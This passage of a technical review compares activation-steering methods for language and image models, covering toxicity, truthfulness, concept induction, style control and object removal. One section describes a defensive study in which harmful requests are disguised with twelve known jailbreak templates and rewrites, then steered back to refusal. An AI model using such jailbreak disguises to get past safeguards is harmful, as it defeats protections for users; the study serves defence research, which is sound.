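| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Normalisation | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.75 | 1.07 |
| | Attention | 3.00 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
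| Gemma2-2B | Normalisation | 4.00 | 2.38 | 1.35 | 0.73 |
| | Attention | 4.00 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Normalisation | 4.30 | 7.23 | 5.62 | 2.30 |
| | Attention | 4.30 | 2.83 | 2.23 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Normalisation | 3.92 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 1.88 |
| | Attention | 3.92 | 2.97 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

Applying Linear-AcT to the normalisation layers of DeepSeek-7B raises the toxicity rate from 4.30% to 5.62% on RTP and from 18.6% to 24.3% on TET. ITI-C does even worse. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Linear-AcT in these layers lowers toxicity slightly on RTP but raises it from 23.1% to 25.5% on TET. Linear-AcT had done best in these layers in the first experiment, so a user who chose them based on that result could have ended up with a more toxic model.

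The names of the layers may explain part of this. In Gemma2-2B, the "post" layers normalise the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks just before the model adds them to the residual stream. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-7B have no layers in that position. Their layer with the matching name normalises the input to the feed-forward block, so the same setting steers a different part of the network.

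LinEAS works much better in these layers, as expected from a loss that accounts for effects on later layers. It lowers toxicity in all eight rows, but its results still depend on the layer. On Gemma2-2B, its toxicity rate almost triples when the intervention moves to the attention outputs, where it does worse than ITI-C and Linear-AcT. On the two larger models, intervening on the attention outputs gives similar or lower toxicity than intervening on the normalisation layers but does more damage to other capabilities, with MMLU down by 2.0 points on DeepSeek-7B and 2.9 on Qwen2.5-7B.

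### Rare events and an imperfect classifier

A rate of 0.56% means five or six flagged continuations in a run of 1,000. At such low rates, chance alone moves the result by about 0.24 points from run to run, which is close to the variation Rodríguez and colleagues observed for Linear-AcT. If two methods each produce $n$ continuations and have true rates near $p$, the standard error of the difference is

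$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Separating ITI-C's 0.74% from the mean shift's 0.54% by two standard errors would take about 13,000 continuations per method, and the experiment had 5,000. TET is more informative because the models produce hundreds of toxic continuations on it, compared with a few dozen on RTP. All the models in these experiments have nine billion parameters or fewer. The problem would be worse with larger chat models, because RTP has little toxicity to measure when a model almost never writes anything toxic after an ordinary prompt.

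Classifier errors matter more as the true rate falls. If the classifier catches a share $s$ of toxic texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the measured rate is

$$sp+f(1-p) .$$

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of toxic text ($s$) and wrongly flags 0.5% of non-toxic text ($f$). Gemma's measured rate of 4.17% then corresponds to a true rate of 4.6%, and Linear-AcT's 0.56% corresponds to 0.08%, because nearly all the text still flagged after steering is non-toxic. The true reduction would be about sixtyfold. Suppose instead that there are no false positives, and that the classifier still catches 80% of toxic text before steering but only 40% afterward, because the remaining toxicity is subtler. The true rates would then be 5.2% and 1.4%, less than a fourfold reduction.

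Both sets of error rates are invented, but they show that the factor of 7.5 means little by itself. On the same model, toxicity fell by a factor of 3.2 as scored by the language model judge. Since both measures fall steeply, there is little doubt that steering reduces toxicity, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

### Text that is harmless because it is broken

CAA had the lowest toxicity in the LinEAS experiments. When it was applied at full strength in every layer of DeepSeek-7B, 0.07% of continuations on RTP were toxic. But it also raised Wikipedia perplexity above 1,000 and lowered MMLU accuracy to 23%, which is worse than guessing. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues discount the result because "random sentences are not toxic".

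Mean-AcT also lacks a slope but worked as well as Linear-AcT, so the missing slope can't be CAA's main problem. More likely, CAA's shifts overshoot when applied in successive layers, as separately fitted maps do. When the researchers applied CAA only in the middle layer, the text stayed intact but toxicity hardly changed, and on Gemma2-2B it rose from 4.0% to 4.9%.

Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU easily reveal a collapse of this size, but they are less reliable for small differences. With 32 sentences, ITI-C lowered Wikipedia perplexity on all four models by 5% to 10%, meaning the steered models predicted encyclopaedia text better than the unsteered ones. Jigsaw's comments come from Wikipedia's discussion pages, so steering towards the polite ones may also help the models predict Wikipedia's articles. A method with slightly lower perplexity than another has therefore not necessarily damaged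 the model less.

### Linear-AcT as a defence against jailbreaks

Other groups have had mixed results with Linear-AcT. In the CHaRS experiments, it reduced toxicity on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B about as much as in the original paper, but in the COBRAS tests it had only a slight effect on four larger models. None of these toxicity tests involves a jailbreak.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. Three of the six researchers also worked on Linear-AcT, so the study is not independent, though they are unlikely to have set the method up badly. They took 808 harmful requests and disguised each with twelve known jailbreaks. Six of the jailbreaks wrap the request in a template, and the other six rewrite it. They used half of the requests, with five of the templates, for fitting, and the other half, with all twelve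 jailbreaks, for testing. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Linear-AcT learned to map activations on jailbreak prompts to those on the same requests without the disguise. This target is unusual because its text is just as harmful as the source text. The models have learned to refuse the undisguised requests, however, so a successful map removes the disguise's effect on the activations and the model then refuses as it was trained to.

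Their own method, CC-Delta, uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer one, in which most entries, called features, are zero. CC-Delta works in three steps:

1. Compare the features on the words of a harmful request when it stands alone and when the same words stand inside a jailbreak template.
2. Keep the features that change consistently across requests, according to a statistical test.
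3. During generation, shift the strongest of those features by their average change and convert the result back into an ordinary activation vector.

Assogba and colleagues compared the methods more carefully than most toxicity papers do. They measured safety with two evaluators that score how much a reply helps with the harmful request. They measured usefulness with MMLU, the fluency of replies, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. For each of several limits on how far any of these three usefulness scores could fall, they chose each method's safest setting. This gives a curve for each method, so a method can't win simply by steering harder.

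CC-Delta had the best curve of the three adjustable methods on all four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the curves for Linear-AcT and CAA had sudden jumps, where a slightly looser limit led to a very different balance of safety and usefulness. On the seven jailbreaks absent from the fitting data, CC-Delta performed best, followed by CAA and then Linear-AcT. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on deliberately disturbed activations, reached higher peak safety than CC-Delta on three models, but it used about twice as much data and its strength can't be adjusted afterwards.

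CC-Delta's main tradeoff was between safety and IFEval scores, which moved in roughly opposite directions on every model. This tradeoff may be hard to avoid, since a jailbreak template is itself a set of instructions and the defence works by making the model ignore it.

Linear-AcT does worse than a mean shift here too, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slope, because Linear-AcT steered all layers and CAA only one. CC-Delta is itself a mean shift, since for a fixed choice of features and strength, its three steps reduce to adding one constant vector to the activations in a single layer. It outperforms CAA because its vector is better, which seems to be due to how it selects features. When Assogba and colleagues dropped both the word matching and the statistical test on Llama 3.1 8B, the method became very safe but nearly useless.

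## Inducing concepts and truthfulness in text

Fitting a slope made no measurable difference to toxicity. The best evidence that it helps comes from inducing concepts, where the map adds something to the text instead of removing it.

### Making a model write about football

Rodríguez and colleagues chose seven concepts: football, cloud, baby, church, book, flower and balloon. For each one, they used 700 random sentences about other concepts as the source distribution and 700 sentences containing the concept as the target, taken from OneSec, a dataset that labels words with their meanings. They then generated 500 texts with Gemma2-2B at each strength and used Llama3-8B-instruct to judge whether each text referred to the concept as defined in WordNet, a lexical database, even if the text didn't name it.

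Linear-AcT worked best near $\lambda=1$, where a median of 87% of the texts contained the concept and their perplexity under Mistral-7B was 8.5. Above 1, perplexity rose quickly and the concept became less common. The mean shift peaked near 2.5. ITI-C needed a strength of about 5 to match Linear-AcT on both measures.

The printed samples all begin with "Once upon a time". Without steering, the model writes about an old man who lives alone in a forest and collects mushrooms. With the flower map at half strength, the old man takes up growing flowers. At full strength, the old man no longer appears, and the text describes a seed, its sepals and the length of its stalks. The football map at half strength produces text about a woman who plays soccer with her friends on Saturdays. At full strength, it produces a short history of the game in England.

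The strength therefore gives gradual control over the concept in these examples, though at the top of its range the fairy tale turns into an encyclopaedia entry. The slope may contribute to this, because OneSec takes its sentences from Wikipedia and a slope below 1 pulls each activation towards the target mean, which could erase whatever marks a text as a story. But ITI-C has no slope and also drifts into reference prose at high strength, so the change of topic alone may explain the shift.

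The range of usable strengths for ITI-C varied between concepts. At a strength of 10, it still produced readable text about football, but its text about clouds broke down into fragments of the word "cirrus". At 5, its cloud sample began with cloud computing, which is the wrong meaning under the WordNet definition, and then contained a joke about the sky.

### What the slope adds

Linear-AcT and the mean shift used the same sentences and layers here, so the slope explains why the best strength fell from 2.5 with the mean shift to 1 with Linear-AcT. This is the clearest case for fitting the slope. At the default strength, a user gets close to the best result with Linear-AcT but steers too weakly with the mean shift.

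A difference in spread could produce this pattern. Sentences about football are probably more alike than sentences on arbitrary topics, so the target distribution should often be narrower than the source. Suppose a unit's activations are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5 on general sentences, and mean 1 and standard deviation 1 on football sentences.

| Activations | Mean | Standard deviation | Share above 0 | Share above 5 |
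|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football sentences | 1 | 1 | 84% | almost none |
| Mean shift, $\lambda=1$ | 1 | 2.5 | 66% | 5% |
| Mean shift, $\lambda=2.5$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Linear-AcT, $\lambda=1$ | 1 | 1 | 84% | almost none |

At $\lambda=1$ the mean shift leaves a third of the activations below 0, compared with 16% for real football sentences. The shift moves every activation by the same amount, so raising more of them above 0 also sends others far beyond the target. If a text fails the judge's test mainly when its activations are too low, a stronger shift will score better even though it matches the target distribution less well. This is a possible explanation, not a measured one, because the numbers are chosen to give 2.5 and Rodríguez and colleagues published spreads only for toxic and harmless sentences.

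ITI-C adds only a constant vector, yet at the right strength it induces the concepts about as often and as fluently as Linear-AcT. The slope's main contribution is therefore that the user knows the right strength in advance. The comparison is not exact, because ITI-C steered the attention outputs and Linear-AcT the normalisation layers, a choice based on the toxicity results.

The experiment also covers only one small model and seven everyday nouns. It doesn't measure the maps' effect on MMLU or Wikipedia perplexity, or compare them with the obvious alternative of asking the model for a text about football. *GAPS* (2026), a later steering paper, reuses the seven concepts and their definitions, so its comparisons share some of these limits.

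*Steering by Influence*, a later paper, argues that a few tokens dominate the averages behind such maps, so the maps capture particular words more than themes. The judge in the original experiment couldn't easily detect this. It accepted texts that never used the word "flower", but nothing required it to reject a text that mentioned flowers but was about something else.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which introduces a competing method, ran a harder test with AxBench, in which an instruction-tuned model must respond to ordinary requests while working in a given concept. The concept, the response to the request and the fluency are each rated from 0 to 2, and the score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. The paper fitted Linear-AcT on 72 examples per side and tried eleven strengths from 0.2 to 4. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, steering every layer worked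 better than steering one, but the average score was only 0.187. When the model only has to continue "Once upon a time", a text that abandons the old man for a botany lesson counts as a success, whereas on AxBench that would be like ignoring the request.

### Truthful answers to multiple-choice questions

Rodríguez and colleagues tested truthfulness on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. Before each test question, they placed six example questions and answers, including a nonsense question answered with "I have no comment". They then computed the model's probability for each answer option. MC1 is the share of questions for which the true answer is the most likely option. MC2 is the share of probability on true answers when a question has several true and false ones.

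The table shows each method with its best choice of layers, as means over five runs.

| Model and method | MC1 (%) | MC2 (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 21.05 | 32.80 | 53.10 |
| AURA | 21.20 | 32.88 | 52.73 |
| ActAdd | 23.01 | 34.76 | 52.83 |
| ITI-C | 24.53 | 37.06 | 51.39 |
| Mean-AcT | 25.07 | 38.68 | 51.81 |
| Linear-AcT | 26.00 | 40.17 | 51.47 |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 25.46 | 40.27 | 65.35 |
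| AURA | 25.34 | 40.47 | 65.37 |
| ActAdd | 26.19 | 40.88 | 65.42 |
| ITI-C | 30.11 | 45.41 | 64.71 |
| Mean-AcT | 32.88 | 48.23 | 64.83 |
| Linear-AcT | 33.22 | 48.69 | 64.78 |

Linear-AcT raises MC1 by 5 points on Gemma and nearly 8 on Llama, or about 40 and 63 more correct answers. Its MMLU score falls by 1.6 points on Gemma and 0.6 on Llama. The researchers set ITI-C's strength to give a similar MMLU score, so weaker steering can't explain its lower MC1. On Llama, ITI-C's MC1 is 3.1 points below Linear-AcT's, a difference of about 25 questions.

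Most of the gain comes from the shift. On Llama the slope adds 0.34 points to MC1, about three questions, with a standard error of 0.26 if the reported spreads are standard deviations over the runs. On Gemma it adds 0.93 points, only eight questions, with a standard error of 0.17, so the improvement is probably real for this set of questions.

Those results are for the best layers, which for both transport methods were all the normalisation layers together. When Linear-AcT steered Llama's feed-forward outputs instead, MC1 was 26.4%, and MC2 fell to 39.3%, below the unsteered model. MMLU dropped to 61.0% and varied by 3.1 points between runs. The mean shift in the same layers kept MMLU at 65.0% and raised MC2 slightly, to 41.3%, so adding a slope made the results worse here. ITI-C did much better than both, with an MC1 of 30.1%.

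### Whether a higher score means a more truthful model

Steering doesn't teach the model new facts, and its MMLU score fell slightly. The most likely explanation for the gain is that the steered model ranks a common misconception first less often when it already has the information to choose a true answer. That would be worthwhile, though even the best steered model still ranks a false answer first on two thirds of the questions.

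A multiple-choice score can also rise without the model becoming more truthful. In this test, the model only assigns probabilities to answers that other people wrote, and those answers differ in style as well as in truth. Since the questions target myths, many true answers are denials, such as "nothing in particular happens". A map that made denials and cautious wording more likely would improve the score regardless of its effect on the model's accuracy on other subjects.

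A small change in probability can also change a question's MC1 score from wrong to right. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, with log-probabilities of −9 and −8, so that the true answer has 27% of the probability between them. Raising its log-probability by 1.1 takes it to 52%, and MC1 now counts the question as right, although a model sampling between the two answers at those probabilities would still give the false one nearly half the time. MC2 is less sensitive to such changes, and it rose by 7 to 8 points as well, so near-ties don't explain all of the gain.

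Rodríguez and colleagues include MMLU partly to check for overfitting to TruthfulQA. MMLU scores would fall if a map damaged the model's general knowledge, but they could stay almost the same if the map had learned how TruthfulQA's true answers tend to sound, so the check would miss that kind of overfitting.

The COBRAS experiments are a better test because they scored free written answers. Linear-AcT improved all four models, so its effect extends beyond ranking fixed options. But CAA's constant vector produced larger gains on three of the four, which again gives little support for including a slope. Both tests use the same benchmark, and neither shows whether a steered model would, for example, invent fewer references or agree less readily with a user's mistake.

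### Two concepts at once

Someone who wants a story about an elephant and fishing could fit a map to sentences that contain both. Fitting a map for every pair becomes impractical with many concepts, since 100 concepts make 4,950 pairs. Fitting one map per concept and applying two in turn would be more convenient.

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tried inducing two concepts at once in Gemma2-2B, using pairs drawn from day, night, elephant, football and fishing. They used a larger model, Gemma2-27B, to generate 50 sentences for each concept and 50 about general situations. The general sentences served as the source for all five maps. At each steered layer, the activation passed through the first concept's map and then the second's. The researchers tested every pair in both orders, with 200 continuations of "Once upon a time", and used Qwen-7B-Instruct to judge which concepts appeared.

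| Method | Concept present, one map (%) | Either concept present, two concepts (%) | Both present, two concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 82 | 17 | 1.3 |
| LinEAS | 73 | 52 | 19 |
| Prompting | not tested | 39 | 17 |

LinEAS, which trains its maps jointly across layers, is somewhat weaker at inducing single concepts but far better at combining them. Its 73% figure comes from training without a sparsity penalty, and its 19% figure from training with one.

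Linear-AcT's drop from 82% to 17% suggests that the text became incoherent. Both concepts usually disappeared, whereas the second should still have appeared in most texts if its map had only overwritten the first. The samples for fishing and elephant fit this explanation. Only two of Linear-AcT's 200 texts passed as containing both concepts, and those two are barely readable strings of phrases about a bull elephant and a river. For LinEAS, 25 passed, including one in which a man fishing in a river meets a thirsty pink baby elephant and gives it a drink. Linear-AcT did write coherent sentences for night and football, so the failure is worse for some pairs than for others.

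### Why the order matters

Affine maps generally give different results in different orders. Take a unit where the fishing map is $F(a)=0.5a+3$ and the elephant map is $E(a)=2a-1$, and start from an activation of 2:

$$E(F(2))=2\times4-1=7$$
$$F(E(2))=0.5\times3+3=4.5$$

Whichever map comes second also rescales the first map's offset. For slopes $\omega_1,\omega_2$ and offsets $\beta_1,\beta_2$, applying map 1 first gives a result that exceeds the other order by

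$$\beta_1(\omega_2-1)-\beta_2(\omega_1-1).$$

This is zero for every choice of offsets only if both slopes are 1. Mean shifts have slope 1, so they commute. The slope that helped with single concepts makes the order matter when inducing two.

Order is only part of the problem, because a pair of maps can fail in both orders. Each map is fitted to activations from general text, but the second receives activations that the first has already moved. If both maps have a slope of 0.4, the unit keeps only 16% of its original spread. If elephant and fishing sentences share a difference from general text, such as describing outdoor scenes, the two maps correct for it twice. Fitting layers separately causes the same overshoot across layers. Fitting Linear-AcT in sequence doesn't prevent it within a layer, because each concept's fit accounts only for that concept's own maps in earlier layers.

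A sparsity penalty reduces the overlap. Two maps that change different units in a layer commute and can't correct the same unit twice, although their effects still mix in later layers. LinEAS produced both concepts in 16% of texts without the penalty, and the penalty added only three percentage points, so most of the improvement over Linear-AcT came from joint training.

Part of the advantage may also come from LinEAS steering more weakly, as its lower score on single concepts suggests. The comparison doesn't include Linear-AcT at reduced strength, which would show whether two half-strength maps combine better than two full-strength ones. It also leaves out mean shifts, which would help separate overshooting from order effects, since they can overshoot but give the same result in any order.

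### Asking for the concepts instead

For the prompting baseline, the researchers told the model to continue the text and include both concepts. Both appeared in 17% of texts with prompting and 19% with LinEAS, while at least one appeared in 39% with prompting and 52% with LinEAS. They call prompting a strong baseline because it states the concepts in words, whereas LinEAS relies only on activations.

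The two-point lead on joint presence is weak evidence that LinEAS works better than the prompt. The 19% comes from a penalised version of LinEAS, one of several the researchers tried, and the version without a penalty scored 16%, below the prompt. The lead on getting at least one concept into the text is more convincing.

Prompting was also at a disadvantage because this experiment used the base version of Gemma2-2B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model would probably include an elephant and a fishing rod far more often than one time in six. The prompt's wording matters too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a set of tests for steering methods, includes two prompting baselines, a fixed instruction much like this one and a short introduction that a language model writes for each concept.

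When the concept is a named object and the model follows instructions, it makes sense to try a prompt first, since it needs no example sentences or access to the activations. Transport maps are easier to justify when the user wants to control how much of a concept appears, or has examples of a quality that is hard to describe. The composition experiment tests neither case.

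## Controlling image style and removing objects

Users can ask an image model for a sketch of a cat, but it is hard to specify in words how sketchy the picture should be. Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether Linear-AcT can control the degree of an image style with a strength setting from 0 to 1, and whether the same kind of map can remove objects that a prompt excludes.

### Fitting maps to pictures

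An image model computes activations at many positions in the picture, much as a language model does at many tokens. Rodríguez and colleagues average each unit over the positions, so each image supplies one number per unit, and then apply the fitted map at every position separately. For styles, the procedure is:

1. Take 2,048 captions from COCO Captions, a collection of photographs with written descriptions. These plain captions are the source.
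2. Append style tags written by a language model. The tagged captions are the target.
3. Run both sets through the image model and fit the maps as for text.
4. Generate images from 512 other captions, without any style words, at different strengths.

The styles were anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, impressionism, sketch and watercolour. The models were a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and FLUX.1 Schnell, both of which need only four denoising steps. In SDXL, the researchers steered every normalisation layer of the denoiser. In FLUX, they steered the outputs of all the initial blocks, which combine text and image, and of the first 15 single-stream blocks that follow. They left the last blocks alone because changes close to the output tended to spoil the image.

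A map fitted to averages moves an image's average activation as intended, as it does with tokens, but its slope also scales the differences between positions, which were not used in the fit. A slope of 0.6 would reduce a unit's contrast across the image by 40%. Much of an image's layout depends on these differences, and a mean shift doesn't change them.

### Adding a style

On SDXL, a CLIP-based classifier found the wanted style in about 12% of images before steering and about 95% at full strength. The steered images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Linear-AcT and the mean shift scored highest on style at $\lambda=1$ on both SDXL and FLUX. The plots run to strengths of 10, so these peaks probably aren't just a result of where the sweep stopped. ITI-C peaked at 2 on SDXL and at 1 on FLUX.

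In text, the slope's clearest benefit was to lower the best strength to 1. For image styles, the mean shift already works best at a strength of 1, so the case for the slope rests on how the pictures look. The researchers comment on the pictures for three captions per model.

| Model and caption | Linear-AcT | Mean-AcT | ITI-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, plane on a lake | All styles work | Fails on art nouveau | Noise in art nouveau and cyberpunk |
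| SDXL, fire truck | No problem noted | Fails on impressionism and art nouveau | Strongest style, but noisy art nouveau |
| SDXL, sandwich | No problem noted | No problem noted | Style doesn't build up gradually |
| FLUX, zebras | All styles work | No problem noted | Fails on cyberpunk and anime |
| FLUX, cat in a sink | Weak sketch and watercolour | Weak sketch and watercolour | Fails on cyberpunk |
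| FLUX, truck | Mild impressionism and watercolour | Mild impressionism and watercolour | Fails on anime and cyberpunk |

The slope seems to make the art nouveau style work on SDXL, though two pictures are little evidence. On FLUX, both transport methods are reportedly weak on the same styles. This may be because the blocks that were not steered determine fine texture, such as pencil lines and washes of paint, but nobody has tested this explanation.

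The target captions describe subjects as well as style. The cyberpunk tags include androids and rain-soaked streets, and the impressionism tags include water lilies, haystacks and Rouen Cathedral. A map that matched the target perfectly would therefore tend to add some of these subjects to the images. This may be why CHaRS, the clustered method, turned horses into cars when it steered strongly towards cyberpunk.

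Since the tagged captions supply the target, the model can presumably already produce the style when prompted for it. The map adds control over how strong the style is. SDXL's guidance setting, which controls how closely the model follows the prompt, is a poor substitute. In the researchers' art nouveau example, low guidance weakens the style but also removes almost all the content.

### What CLIP scores can establish

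To count as cyberpunk, an image only has to fit that label better than "something". This is a low bar, and the 12% of unsteered images that pass are probably mostly false alarms. Random false alarms hardly affect the main result, however. If the classifier wrongly accepted 12% of plain images and never missed a styled one, a measured 95% would mean a true rate of

$$\frac{0.95-0.12}{1-0.12}\approx94\% .$$

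Systematic errors are more worrying, because a purple haze might get a high CLIP score without making a convincing cyberpunk picture. The researchers' own comparison shows signs of this problem. ITI-C scores well, but they found that its best-scoring images exaggerate the style and distort the content, and they ask readers to compare the pictures directly.

The share of images that pass is also weak evidence of how gradually any single image changes. If each of 100 images switched abruptly from photograph to cyberpunk, at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the curve would still rise smoothly. At $\lambda=0.5$, half of the images would pass and none would look half cyberpunk. The claim of fine-grained control therefore depends on example pictures.

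Those examples don't all agree. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows FLUX images in which steering along a straight direction keeps the original attribute for a while and then switches suddenly, whereas its own nonlinear method passes through intermediate stages. That baseline isn't Linear-AcT, because it takes a direction from one block and adds it in all later blocks. Still, it is a reason to inspect individual images at several strengths. The paper also uses a more informative CLIP measure,

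$$\cos\big(\phi(I_\alpha)-\phi(I_0),\ t_1-t_0\big),$$

where $\phi(I_\alpha)$ and $\phi(I_0)$ are CLIP's vectors for the steered and unsteered images, and $t_1$ and $t_0$ are its vectors for the wanted and original attributes. This asks whether the image changed in the right direction. A further measure compares the steered image with one that the model makes from a direct prompt and the same random seed, which tests steering against the obvious alternative.

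Keeping 80% of the similarity to the caption could also well mean losing more than a fifth of the content, because an unrelated caption doesn't score zero. To take invented scores, if a matching caption scored 0.30 and an unrelated one 0.15, then 80% of the matching score would be 0.24, which is only 60% of the way from unrelated to matching.

Later papers reuse this set-up with the mean shift as their baseline. Nguyen and colleagues steered FLUX towards cyberpunk and steampunk, again with 2,048 captions for fitting and 512 for testing. At strengths from 0.4 to 0.8, their PID version of Mean-AcT produced more of the target style than the plain version, with a slightly lower CLIPScore. This may only be because it steers harder at the same nominal strength. *Kernelized Activation Steering* reports higher cyberpunk scores than Mean-AcT at most strengths, with a high CLIPScore near full strength,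 but it used only 60 captions. With 60 images, a share near 50% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

Methods other than transport can also trade off style and content smoothly. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) does this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a different lightweight change to the activations. It produced 30% to 36% more style shift than LoRA adapters with the same number of trained parameters and similar content preservation.

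### Removing an object the prompt rules out

Image models often draw what users tell them to leave out. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 tend to draw a pink elephant when told not to. Some models accept a negative prompt that lists unwanted things, but Rodríguez and colleagues show that SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 can still draw pink elephants, gorillas and white bears even when the negative prompt lists them.

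A simplified calculation suggests why. With a negative prompt, the model makes one noise prediction for each prompt and exaggerates the difference with a weight $w>1$:

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{neg}}+w(\epsilon_{\text{pos}}-\epsilon_{\text{neg}}).$$

Let $b$ be the prediction without any text, and suppose that the scene adds $s$ and any mention of the elephant adds $e$, even in a sentence that says it is absent. Then $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}=b+s+e$ and $\epsilon_{\text{neg}}=b+e$, which gives

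$$\epsilon=b+ws+e .$$

Without the negative prompt, the elephant's weight would be $w$. The negative prompt lowers it only to 1, not to 0. If the main prompt didn't mention the elephant, the weight would be $1-w$, which is negative, and the model would steer away from it. Real contributions don't add up this neatly, but the calculation suggests that deleting the sentence about the elephant would be an easy remedy. The researchers don't compare their maps with this remedy.

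To fit removal maps, the researchers added phrases such as "with a gorilla in plain view" to 2,048 captions, using the altered captions as the source and the plain ones as the target. To test the maps, they added denials such as "a gorilla cannot be seen anywhere" to 512 other captions. The maps are thus fitted on captions that include the object but have to work on captions that exclude it. This can succeed only if the model processes the two kinds of caption in similar ways, which is presumably also why it draws objects that the prompt rules out.

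Transport removed the objects more effectively than ITI-C and preserved more of the scene, as measured by CLIP scores. In one SDXL example, a pink elephant on a plate of food fades away as the strength rises from 0 to 1. Mean-AcT also worked on SDXL, so the slope of the linear map doesn't seem necessary for removal. ITI-C worked best at strengths of 4 on SDXL and 5 on FLUX, but at those strengths it often changed or blurred the rest of the picture.

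In the published SDXL examples, both transport methods removed the targeted object from a picture of a vase and from one of bananas beside a coin, but at full strength they sometimes changed the scene too. On FLUX, Linear-AcT left a white bear in three of the four scenes shown and a gorilla in one. ITI-C removed the object from these FLUX scenes at its best strength, so the paper's statement that ITI-C fails at this task fits the SDXL results better than the FLUX results.

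Averaging over positions could explain some of this. Suppose an elephant covers a tenth of the picture and raises a unit's activation from 0 to 5 there. The image's average rises by only 0.5, so a mean shift subtracts 0.5 everywhere. The elephant's positions go from 5 to 4.5, while the background goes from 0 to −0.5. The correction is too weak where the object is and unnecessary elsewhere. Removal still often works, perhaps because small shifts in many units and layers add up before the picture's layout is settled. A style usually covers the whole picture, so the average represents it better.

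*SHIFT* (2026) steers FLUX with a separate correction for each token in the part of the model that processes text, rather than a single pooled direction. It scales the corrections by their relevance to the prompt, so a user can control several concepts independently.

### LinEAS on a one-step model

Both experiments above used thousands of captions, but for the LinEAS preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues used only 32 source and 32 target prompts to steer DMD2, a one-step version of SDXL. Here, CLIPScore measures similarity to the style prompt instead of the original caption, so a higher score means the image matches the style more closely. LinEAS scored 0.30 and Linear-AcT 0.29, and their images were about equally similar to the unsteered ones.

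The researchers say this small difference in CLIPScore corresponds to a large difference in quality. In their examples, Linear-AcT gives most robot pictures the same dark blue and purple palette and turns a child's-painting style into blurred shapes, while LinEAS produces sharper and more varied images. If that holds generally, CLIPScore barely reflects the main benefit of joint training.

Ten participants also compared the methods on 20 prompts for each of five concepts, making 1,000 choices in total. They preferred LinEAS in 63.3% of cases, Linear-AcT in 24.4% and ITI-C in 12.4%. If the reported spread of 6.6 points for LinEAS is a standard deviation across participants, the standard error is about 2.1 points. Three equally good methods would get 33.3% each, so chance variation among raters can't explain LinEAS's lead.

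It is uncertain how far the preference extends beyond these five concepts, because the thousand choices covered only 100 comparisons and so are much less informative than choices about a thousand different ones would be. The question, "Which image blends best prompt and style, while remaining faithful to the untouched output?", also combined several criteria, so a participant could choose an image for its style or because it had changed less. Linear-AcT had only 32 examples per side. With more, it nearly caught up with LinEAS on toxicity, and the same might happen with images.

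The final version of LinEAS tests concept removal instead. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a co-author's thesis with a chapter based on that version, describes 15 concepts: five styles, five objects such as cars and hourglasses, and five camera effects such as fisheye.

| Method | Similarity to the unsteered image | Similarity to the unwanted concept | Participants' preference |
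|---|---|---|---|
| ITI-C | 0.24 | 0.19 | 12.4% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.45 | 0.18 | 24.4% |
| LinEAS | 0.66 | 0.18 | 63.3% |

LinEAS keeps the picture much closer to the original at almost equal similarity to the unwanted concept. This is better evidence for joint training than the 0.01 difference in style. But a method that did nothing would have a perfect score in the first column, and the comparison doesn't include the unsteered model's similarity to the concept, so it doesn't show how much of the concept any method removed.

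The preference figures and the question are the same as in the preprint's test of adding styles, so they probably come from the same study. Answers to a question about blending prompt and style give little evidence about removal.

The thesis also compares steering different layers of DMD2 with LinEAS. Steering all 256 normalisation layers gave a similarity of 0.714 to the original image and 0.131 to the unwanted concept. Steering 70 feed-forward modules gave 0.780 and 0.137, and steering the 280 projections that set the attention weights gave 0.935 and 0.157. The thesis calls the normalisation layers the best trade-off, but someone who cares more about preserving the original image could reasonably choose the feed-forward modules.

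These figures also show that the measure is sensitive to the set-up. With the same layers and number of concepts, LinEAS scores 0.131 for the unwanted concept here and 0.18 in the comparison of methods. That gap is larger than any difference between methods in that comparison or between layers in this one. The two experiments may have used different strengths or test prompts.

Inverting a removal map can make it add the concept instead. The researchers inverted each trained map, replacing $\omega x+b$ with $(x-b)/\omega$, and the inverted maps tended to induce what the originals had removed. This is expected for a single layer, since the inverse of a map from source to target leads from target to source. It is less obvious across many layers, because the network's own layers between the maps still run forwards. The inverse can also be unstable, as a slope of 0.1 becomes a slope of 10. In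 the abstract of the final paper, Rodriguez and colleagues claim an advantage for both removing and adding concepts. In the thesis, the scores cover removal, while the evidence for adding is a set of example pictures.

### Linear-AcT as a baseline for safe images

Removing violent or sexual content is a more practical test than removing pink elephants. To test this, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, built 2,300 pairs of similar safe and unsafe prompts, such as a spiderweb tattoo with and without a swastika in its centre. They steered Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and Infinity, an autoregressive image model.

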